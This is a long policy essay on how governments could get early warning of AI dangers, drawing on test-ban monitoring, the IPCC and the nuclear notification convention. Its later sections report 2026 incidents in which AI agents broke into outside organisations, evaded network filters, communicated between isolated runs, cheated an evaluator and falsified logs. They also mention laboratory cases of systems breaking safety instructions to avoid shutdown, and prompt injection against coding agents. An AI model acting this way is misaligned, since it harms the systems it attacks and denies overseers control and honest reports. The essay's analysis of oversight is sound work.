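Open-weight models also help to estimate lead time. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays near its present size, governments will have four to seven months after a test reveals a dangerous ability in a closed model before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no working safeguards. AISI warned that the result could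 not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Tests of open-weight models also give no early warning about the frontier, because they show only what it could do months ago.

Outsiders can learn much less about closed models, and debates about them that rely on public evidence give governments little to act on. When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* tried to settle the matter by gathering all the public evidence it could find. Sceptics argued, among other things, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and had been released without catastrophe. This argument is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and attackers may need time to learn to use a new tool.

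Data centres are easier to see than models. Satellites can photograph them during construction, and they need large supplies of power and cooling. A single company has at least 80% of the market at several stages of the chip supply chain, so a determined group of governments could count a large share of the chips at the source. The Panel reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. These figures exclude any clusters that the list's compilers missed.

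A chip count puts an upper limit on the amount of training. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of that capacity. In 100 days it could perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is more than three times California's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations. From outside, however, a data centre used to train one very large model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. The count also misses improvements that need little extra computing power, which may include a better training method or new tools. Governments can use data on chips to learn who could build a frontier model and roughly when, but not what the model will be able to do.

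Public incident databases, such as those run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collect cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. They are independent of the developers and can show that one type of accident is recurring in several countries. But they rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly record what journalists noticed. A rise in recorded incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are covering it more. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to know how many people use each system and for what, and the companies hold that data.

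The nearest equivalent of a seismic wave is the trace that an attack leaves on the victim's systems. Logs record which machines connected, which commands they ran and how fast, and the victim can read them without the attacker's permission. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

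Victims often cannot tell from their logs which model was used in an attack, or whether one was used at all. Thousands of well-chosen commands an hour may point to an agent, but a skilled person with ordinary software can produce a similar pattern. Test-ban analysts have a similar difficulty telling chemical explosions from nuclear ones, and need to detect radioactive xenon to be sure. Investigators of an AI attack usually need the developer's logs, so they again depend on consent. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer has logs to share. Victims may also keep quiet to protect their reputations, and by the time they report an attack, the harm has begun.

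### Models that only the developer uses

Nearly all of these sources fail for a model that a company has built but not released. Customers cannot try it, researchers cannot download it, and competitors have no reason to know that it exists. A satellite photograph of the data centre looks the same with or without it. The model leaves no traces on other networks unless an agent escapes from the company's own. This is the largest gap in what outsiders can learn, and it covers the models that matter most for early warning, because a developer's newest model is always internal before it is released.

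Government testing reveals little about models still in development, since most of it is tied to release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting models just before release does not control or slow the frontier of development. A company can work with a model for months before planning to sell it, and if it decides never to sell the model, the test never happens. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly asked the White House to let them keep comparing versions of their models during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. European rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market.

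How much warning time an outside body loses depends on how long companies keep their models internal before release. At the four-month doubling rate, a company whose best internal model is three months ahead of its released one has a system that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. With a six-month lead, the tasks are 2.8 times as long. Few outsiders know how long the internal period actually is, and a company under pressure over a release could extend it.

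Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping early models private. Half-finished versions are unreliable, outsiders could leak trade secrets, and each additional person with access makes theft easier. A model with a few hundred users inside one company also gives criminals fewer opportunities than one with millions of customers. But some dangers arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, possibly before its safeguards were finished. Companies also use their best models to help build the next ones, which the Panel describes as an increasingly important advantage. An internal model can therefore speed up the development that a warning body is trying to follow.

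California's law is one of the few that cover developers' internal use of frontier models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The summaries give the state some idea of what is happening inside these companies, as the developers themselves describe it. They are exempt from the state's public-records law, and other governments have no right to see them.

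An international body would need something closer to a nuclear declaration, in which each developer regularly lists the models it is training or using, with their test results. It would be hard to know whether the list was complete, because copying a model, unlike removing plutonium, leaves no gap in the accounts. The best substitute is probably to account for the computing power used to train models. In the hypothetical data centre above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take up nearly 30% of the capacity for 100 days, and an evaluator with access to the company's usage records would probably notice a gap of that size. Further training to improve a checkpoint can take a far smaller share, which might be hard to distinguish from the ordinary uncertainty in the accounts.

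## Turning evidence into an agreed finding: the climate panel and the AI panels

After an outside body has learned something about AI, experts still have to agree on what it means. People usually cite the IPCC as the model for this. Its scientists are very good at turning published research into findings that governments accept, but other scientists gave the first warnings about the climate.

### The warnings before the IPCC

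In July 1979 nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to advise the US government on carbon dioxide. They had results from two American teams, whose computer models gave roughly 2 °C and 4 °C of warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Charney's group allowed half a degree for error at each end and arrived at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most probable value. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was still 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

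The group also saw that clear evidence would come late. The oceans take up heat slowly, so measured warming lags behind the gases that cause it. In the foreword to the group's report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the meteorologist Verner Suomi wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". He was describing the problem now called the evidence dilemma in AI.

In 1985 Ramanathan and colleagues calculated that methane, refrigerant gases and other trace gases would together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide. That October, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and added the two effects together. They concluded that the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide could arrive as early as the 2030s, much sooner than with carbon dioxide alone, and urged governments to start considering a treaty.

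The scientists at Villach spoke for themselves, not for their governments. Agrawala (1998), in *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, attributes the IPCC's intergovernmental form partly to the United States, where some officials distrusted conclusions from scientists no government had appointed. The warning was already nine years old when the IPCC began work in 1988. The table gives the IPCC's wording on whether people were causing the warming.

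| Report on the physical science | Years since the previous one | Finding on human influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | – | Unequivocal detection unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | 5 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" influence |
| 2001 | 6 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the recent warming (66–90%) |
| 2007 | 6 | Very likely (over 90%) |
| 2013 | 6 | Human influence extremely likely to be the main cause (over 95%) |
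| 2021 | 8 | Human influence "unequivocal" |

On this record, the IPCC mostly certified a warning that others had given, though its certification mattered a great deal. No government had to respond to Charney or Villach, but governments had taken part in the IPCC's 1990 report and could not easily disown it. Within months of the report they agreed to negotiate a treaty, and in 1992, thirteen years after the Woods Hole meeting, they signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change.

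### How the IPCC produces a finding

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science went through the usual steps. In May 2017 experts met in Addis Ababa to draft an outline, a stage called *scoping*, and governments approved the outline that September. Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors. The IPCC's bureau, which governments elect, chose 234 of the nominees.

The authors wrote a first draft for other experts to review and a second for experts and governments. Reviewers sent about 78,000 comments, and the authors had to answer each one. The authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. Governments went through the summary at an online meeting from 26 July to 6 August, and the IPCC published the report on 9 August.

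The report took almost four years from the approval of its outline. Its newest evidence was about six months old on publication day, which is quick for a report that cites some 14,000 papers. The wait between reports adds far more delay. If the next report appeared eight years later, the newest evidence in the old one would be eight and a half years old. The IPCC can produce a special report faster, but even its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming came out almost three years after governments asked for it.

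IPCC authors describe their certainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. If they cannot justify a probability, they rate their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Both systems require authors to decide how sure they are. However, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that people read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends.

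Governments approve the summary line by line and by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Delegates therefore have more power to remove a finding or make it vague than to invent one. In 2014, for example, they removed charts of emissions by countries' income level from a summary, but the charts stayed in the underlying report.

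### Accuracy and the cost of caution

In the best test of the temperature forecasts, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four reports, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations. A projection can also fail because it assumed the wrong future emissions, which physics cannot predict. When they corrected for this, 14 of the 17 matched.

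In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues argue that scientists tend to underestimate when they are unsure, because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. Their evidence includes sea level, which rose by about 3.3 mm a year after 1990, while the IPCC's best estimate had been below 2 mm. The IPCC does not always underestimate. In 1990 it expected warming of about 0.3 °C a decade if emissions went on growing as usual, but the actual rate has been nearer 0.2 °C, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than it had assumed.

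The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range is the clearest example of how caution can mislead. While the IPCC was drafting the report, satellites showed glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up. No model could reproduce this, and the IPCC's experts could not agree on how much it would add to sea level. The report gave a range of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s and stated that this excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The previous report had given 9 to 88 cm by 2100. Anyone who compared the upper figures without reading the caveat would have concluded that the worst case had fallen by nearly 30 cm, while scientists were becoming more worried.

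The top of the range rose to 98 cm in 2013. In 2021 the panel added that it could not rule out almost 2 m by 2100 with very high emissions. It had taken the panel 14 years to find a way to describe a dangerous possibility without claiming that it was likely.

Defenders of the IPCC reply that caution earned it trust. A government that has watched the wording go from "discernible" to "unequivocal" over 26 years has good reason to think the panel did not exaggerate. One overstatement, a false claim in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, also badly damaged the IPCC's reputation. The defenders' reply is hard to test because there was no bolder panel to compare with the IPCC.

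An agreed finding is most convincing for a slow danger, where governments that miss a warning in one report can still use the next. It is less convincing about what its authors left out. Oppenheimer, O'Neill, Webster and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC should give extreme possibilities as much attention as the points its authors agree on. The IPCC could have reported disagreement honestly without exaggerating.

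### The International AI Safety Report

Governments first tried to copy the IPCC for AI at the summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where they announced what became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK government supports it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, after about six months' work. Bengio described it in a UK government press release as a summary of the existing evidence. For the first full edition, in January 2025, he led 96 experts, with nominations from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

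Governments have less control over this report than over the IPCC's. Their nominees comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide on the content, and nobody approves it line by line, which saves a great deal of time. The January 2025 edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024, so it was only eight weeks behind when it appeared. In those weeks, however, OpenAI published results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests, and Bengio had to add a note about these results at the front.

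The team then dropped its purely annual schedule. It published short *Key Updates* in October and November 2025, because important changes in the field could happen within months or even weeks. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. They also warned that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. They reported that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had raised this alarm on the basis of their own tests, and the experts passed it on.

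### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they decide for themselves when to add a thematic brief.

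More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the UN's AI panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer. The Secretary-General then proposed a list of members, and the General Assembly appointed them. The Inquirer also reported an American objection to how the UN chose the members. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not disqualify them. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models.

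The main difference from the IPCC comes at the end of the process, because the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations. When the Panel presented its first report on 1 July 2026, Bengio, who is also one of its two co-chairs, said the reason was that truth gets distorted when it mixes with what people want. He gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example (in the United Nations' automatic transcript of the briefing). Governments discuss what to do at a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

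An AFP reporter argued at the same briefing that 30 years ago the IPCC had also mostly described the science, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since told governments what to do. She asked whether making no recommendations would limit the Panel. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue existed to find agreement on policy, and that scientists could campaign as individuals. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the Panel's usefulness depend on the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year and has no power to regulate.

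Governments also have some control over the Panel. Under the resolution, the UN supports it from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference at a review in its 82nd session. That session begins in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end in early 2029, so a report that offended many governments could affect the Panel's future.

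The resolution limits the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military AI. In its first report, the Panel took this to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. The boundary is awkward for a general-purpose technology, because an army and a criminal gang could use the same model to break into the same power company. If a state's armed forces were the first to use a model in a new and dangerous way, the Panel could not investigate, even if civilians were likely to face the same danger soon after.

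### The preliminary report of July 2026

The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that the members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, with figures that ran through May. That was fast for a body of 40 people who had first met in March. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the report preliminary and promised a first comprehensive one in 2027, intended for the Global Dialogue in New York that May.

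The Panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and the top score on a test of doctoral-level science rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and noted laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers who hid commands in documents or code fooled widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts.

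The report covers much more than sudden dangers. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages are poorly served. In Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers, translation software has translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Panel also describes benefits, such as eye screening for more than 600,000 people in India.

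The Panel listed the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. They include AI's effects on productivity and jobs, its environmental harms, whether existing governance tools work, and how far AI would help non-state groups to cause a pandemic. Governments would presumably want the earliest possible warning of that last danger. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but the Panel called the actual extent of the risk poorly understood.

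Some of the evidence on jobs conflicts. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel took this as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the two studies also measured different groups, which may explain part of the gap.

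The Panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be, because Bengio leads both. The Panel also cites the report's 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma and for the point that safety depends on developers' goodwill. If the published evidence is wrong or incomplete, both are likely to make the same mistake.

### What forty people can agree on

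Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that forty scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the report as the minimum that everyone accepted, but the formal standard was a little looser. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

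The number of members who must agree can greatly change a panel's finding. Suppose each of the 40 members privately estimates the chance that some danger will arrive within a year, and the estimates form a bell curve around 30% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. About half of them would sign a statement that the chance is at least 30%. If 36 of the 40 have to sign, the highest figure they could agree on drops to about 18%. If all 40 have to sign, it drops to about 8%. A government that had decided to act at 20% would act on the majority's statement but on neither of the others, although the experts' opinions are the same in all three cases.

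If the same rule required 36 members to agree that the danger was *at most* a certain size, the figure would be about 42%. The group's position is therefore a range from 18% to 42%. The panel would mislead readers only if it published just the lower end, much as the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range left out the ice that nobody could model.

The Panel is free to publish the whole range, since it describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. The resolution neither requires nor prevents the use of a likelihood scale like the IPCC's. Saying something useful about dangers that nobody has yet observed is harder. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio has distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. Nearly every early warning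 depends on extrapolation. Barral said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful". That is a fair objection to overstatement, but it would be a poor reason to leave out a danger that half the members considered likely.

### What a panel of this kind can detect first

The table compares the three bodies.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
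| Time between main reports | 5–8 years | About a year, with short updates | A year, with briefs at any time |
| Age of newest evidence at publication | About 6 months (2021) | About 8 weeks (January 2025) | 1–2 months (July 2026) |
| Independence | Scientists write the chapters, but governments can change the summary | Chair and writers control the content | Members control the content |
| Government ownership | High: governments agree the outline, nominate authors and approve the summary | Moderate: governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Moderate: governments appoint the members and can end the mandate |
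| Access to unpublished data | None by right, but most climate data are public | None by right, though AISI hosts the secretariat | None by right, though at least one member works for a developer |

The AI bodies are much faster than the IPCC, largely because they do without line-by-line approval and a four-year drafting process. This may have reduced their authority, since a government can more easily reject a finding it never approved. Faster drafting also doesn't give the panels better access to data. Climate scientists outside government can download temperature records and check a claim themselves, whereas an AI panel often has to wait for a company to publish the equivalent data.

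The Panel's preliminary report, for example, has a box on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A warning should contain facts like these, but the Panel took them from announcements by Anthropic and Mozilla. Anthropic had published its findings on 7 April, 85 days before the Panel's report, so any government that followed the news already had the warning. The Panel's first brief also dealt with an incident that was already public, the attack on Hugging Face (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

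Social harms take longer to reach the Panel. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, while the technology keeps changing. After a study comes out, the Panel needs a month or two to include it, and the next annual report may be up to a year away. Such a harm would therefore appear in an annual report 13 to 38 months after it began. A thematic brief would remove the wait for the next report and cut the longest delay to about 26 months, most of which researchers would still need to do the study.

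A panel can still be the first to notice some things. At Villach, the scientists combined estimates for different gases and found that the danger was decades closer than carbon dioxide alone suggested. Members of an AI panel could do the same with findings that are not alarming on their own. One test might show that models can complete one stage of an attack, a second study that the tools for another stage have become cheap, and a third that the likely victims have no defence. There may be no single research group with a reason to combine these findings. A panel with members from 37 countries is also more likely than an American laboratory to hear that the same fraud is appearing in Manila and Nairobi, or that safeguards fail more often in languages with little training data.

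A panel is also well suited to tracking slow trends, as long as the data are public. It could publish an estimate of when a trend will become dangerous, with a range, and revise it as new results come in. This would provide early warning without secret information, but it would require agreement to publish a forecast that might be wrong.

A panel cannot be the first to learn of a jump in AI ability inside a company, a near miss that nobody reported or a military programme. The resolution allows members to consult outside experts informally, so an employee of a developer could tell a member about an unpublished result. That member would then have to persuade the rest of the panel with evidence that might not be citable.

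## Issuing the warning in time: from Chernobyl to the AI incidents of 2026

An expert panel usually learns about an accident inside a company or a power station only after somebody has reported it. For sudden dangers, governments therefore rely on whoever had the accident to report it. The rules for reporting nuclear accidents date from 1986, when the Soviet government knew about the reactor explosion at Chernobyl for almost three days before it told the world.

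### Chernobyl, hour by hour

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, during a test. The times below are in Moscow time, which was two hours ahead of Sweden.

| Moscow time | Hours since the explosion | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April, 01:23 | 0 | The reactor explodes |
| 26 April, evening | About 19 | A government commission arrives from Moscow |
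| 27 April, 14:00 | 37 | Buses begin to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat |
| 27 April, evening | Over 40 | A station at Kajaani in Finland records raised radiation |
| 28 April, about 09:00 | 56 | A radiation alarm goes off at Sweden's Forsmark power station |
| 28 April, 21:00 | 68 | Soviet television broadcasts a short statement |

Forsmark is on the Baltic coast, about 1,100 km from Chernobyl. The alarm went off because a worker had radioactive material on his shoes, and the managers at first suspected a leak from their own reactors. During the day other Swedish sites reported similar readings, which ruled out Forsmark as the source. The mixture of isotopes looked like it came from a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet agencies whether there had been an accident, and the agencies said they knew of none.

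The statement that evening was a few sentences long. It acknowledged an accident at Chernobyl and damage to a reactor, but did not specify when the accident had happened, how much radiation had escaped or what anyone should do. The Politburo had discussed an announcement earlier that day, so Swedish pressure may not have been the only reason for the statement.

Moscow kept the Chernobyl accident secret for another 12 hours after the alarm went off at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, but the cloud had reached Scandinavia the day before the alarm. A country that learns of a release by measuring it on its own territory has no lead time. If Moscow had warned its neighbours on the morning of 26 April, Sweden would have had roughly a day to prepare.

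A day's warning of a radioactive cloud gives people time to protect themselves. One of the most harmful substances from Chernobyl was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Tablets of ordinary iodine fill the gland and keep the radioactive kind out, but they work best when taken shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it. Polish scientists detected the cloud on 28 April without any warning from Moscow, and the government began to hand out iodine the next day. *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident* (Nauman and Wolff, 1993) reports that 10.5 million children received it.

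Many Soviet families kept giving their children contaminated milk. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected areas, and attributed a substantial share to iodine-131. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so advice to avoid fresh milk for a few weeks would have cost very little.

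### The notification convention

In January 1985, the IAEA published guidelines on reporting accidents, but they were voluntary. After Chernobyl, governments took less than a month to negotiate a binding text, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They adopted it on 26 September 1986, and it entered into force a month later.

The duty falls on the state where the accident happened, or whose company or agency had the accident. It applies to reactors of every kind, including those on warships, and to fuel plants, waste stores, transport and radioactive sources. The state must notify the IAEA and any country that the release may physically affect, reporting what happened, when and where. It must then send information that helps others protect people, such as the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and its own measurements. The IAEA passes the notification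 on to other governments.

The duty to notify has two large gaps. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them, and the five recognised nuclear powers said that they would. The more important gap is that a state has to notify only if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance. In practice, the state that had the accident, which has the most to lose from reporting it, decides whether it was serious enough to report.

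The convention also sets no deadline in hours. It requires notification "forthwith" but has no penalty for a state that stays silent. The IAEA can ask questions, but the convention does not entitle it to send anyone to investigate.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. No country had reported an accident. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they had had one, and none said they had.

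Scientists learned much about the 2017 ruthenium release without help from its source. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, Masson, Steinhauser, Zok and colleagues (2019) combined measurements from most of Europe and traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia. They dated the fuel the way analysts had dated the xenon from North Korea's 2013 test, by comparing two isotopes that decay at different rates. From the ruthenium-106 and ruthenium-103, they concluded that the fuel had left its reactor about two years earlier. The cloud contained almost no other radioactive substances, so it had probably come from a late stage of reprocessing, when a plant has already separated the fuel into its parts.

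The Mayak complex in the southern Urals reprocesses nuclear fuel. In November 2017, Russia's weather service published radioactivity readings from a nearby village that were almost a thousand times higher than the month before. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that any of its plants had had an accident. A Russian commission suggested that the source was a satellite that had burnt up, and Russia has never acknowledged a release.

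The ruthenium case shows that a state can still decline to explain a large radioactive release, even though Chernobyl had shown that it could not hide one for long. Foreign scientists identified the region the ruthenium came from within weeks, but only the operator could have told them at the time what had gone wrong and whether more would be released.

Russia may not have broken the convention, because the levels in Europe were harmless and a government could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for anyone abroad. IRSN, the French radiation protection institute, estimated that an accident of this size would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the plant. People living there needed a warning far more than people in Paris did, but the convention covers only danger that crosses borders.

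### The AI incidents of 2026

No treaty obliges anyone to report an AI accident to another country. In 2026 several AI agents broke into other people's systems during tests or training, and outsiders learned of the break-ins days to months later.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to about four months |
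| An OpenAI agent opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | The Australian government heard of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 5 days to disclosure and 9 to identification |
| An OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the training run and reported it by 25 September | Up to 5 days |

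The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report, and those for Medicare from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (September 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) adds that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September incident. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

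The table can include only disclosed incidents. A developer that never checked its agents' activity would have none to report, so two companies may appear here partly because they checked carefully.

Hugging Face was in much the same position as Forsmark. It found the damage on its own systems and made the attack public before anyone knew the source. But while Soviet officials knew within hours that their reactor had exploded and chose to say nothing, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to establish that its own agents were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already gone public. A duty to notify would have helped in 1986, but it would have had no effect during those nine days in July 2026, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report. Rules for AI accidents therefore have to require developers to monitor their own agents as well as report what they find.

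There were earlier signs. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, between May and July agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. If OpenAI had spotted and understood this behaviour when it began, it might have had weeks of lead time, but no outside body could have seen the behaviour.

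VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Unlike an earthquake, which cannot change its own seismogram, an agent may be able to edit a victim's logs, so investigators will need copies in places that the agents cannot reach.

Even with the logs, people interpret the agents' aims differently. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes them as looking for the answers to their test, ExploitGym. METR investigated independently and, in findings published on 26 August, judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were pursuing a better test result, and nobody had told them to attack a real company to get one.

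### The UN AI Panel's first brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio, its co-chair, said that the three conditions researchers had long named for loss of control had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows the system to do so.

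The brief draws two lessons. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, which better practice could fix. The other, which the Panel considered more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. If that is correct, stronger barriers will help only until agents can understand them and plan around them. The Panel said that stopping this attack gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

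It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one was or when it might come. It added that this uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable. It made no recommendations, but reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adopt.

The brief explained one incident and added a general warning. It came far too late to affect the attack, although it may have reached governments in time to influence how companies train and confine the next generation of agents. As a warning about those agents, it gives no date, probability or threshold for action. The Panel's July report had been just as general. On 1 July, ten days before the attack, The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* carried the report's message that science could not guarantee against catastrophic harm, but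 Hugging Face could not have used that message to protect its servers.

The Panel's brief came ten weeks after the attack ended, mostly because the Panel had to wait for others to publish evidence. It relied on disclosures by the two companies and on METR's investigation. METR and OpenAI published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, and the brief followed 26 days later. Even if the Panel had written the brief overnight, governments would have waited more than six weeks. To warn them sooner, the Panel would need access to the evidence before publication.

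Its careful wording also changed in news coverage. The Panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. The Hindustan Times turned this into a statement that AI safety must no longer be treated as merely a corporate issue. The Panel said that the traditional model of safeguarding was unravelling, but UN News, in Global Issues, wrote that "current firewalls", a specific kind of network protection, were unravelling. Governments that read only the news would have received a firmer and less accurate message than the experts agreed on.

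The Panel's website lists no other thematic brief, so there is none devoted to the Medicare breach, the case that affected a national government.

### How soon developers have to report

The Panel depends on voluntary disclosure, but some governments have begun to require incident reports. The table compares three sets of AI rules with the nuclear convention.

| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | Duty to tell other countries |
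| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear notification convention | A release that could matter for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | The IAEA and the states at risk | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None outside the EU |
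| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | None |
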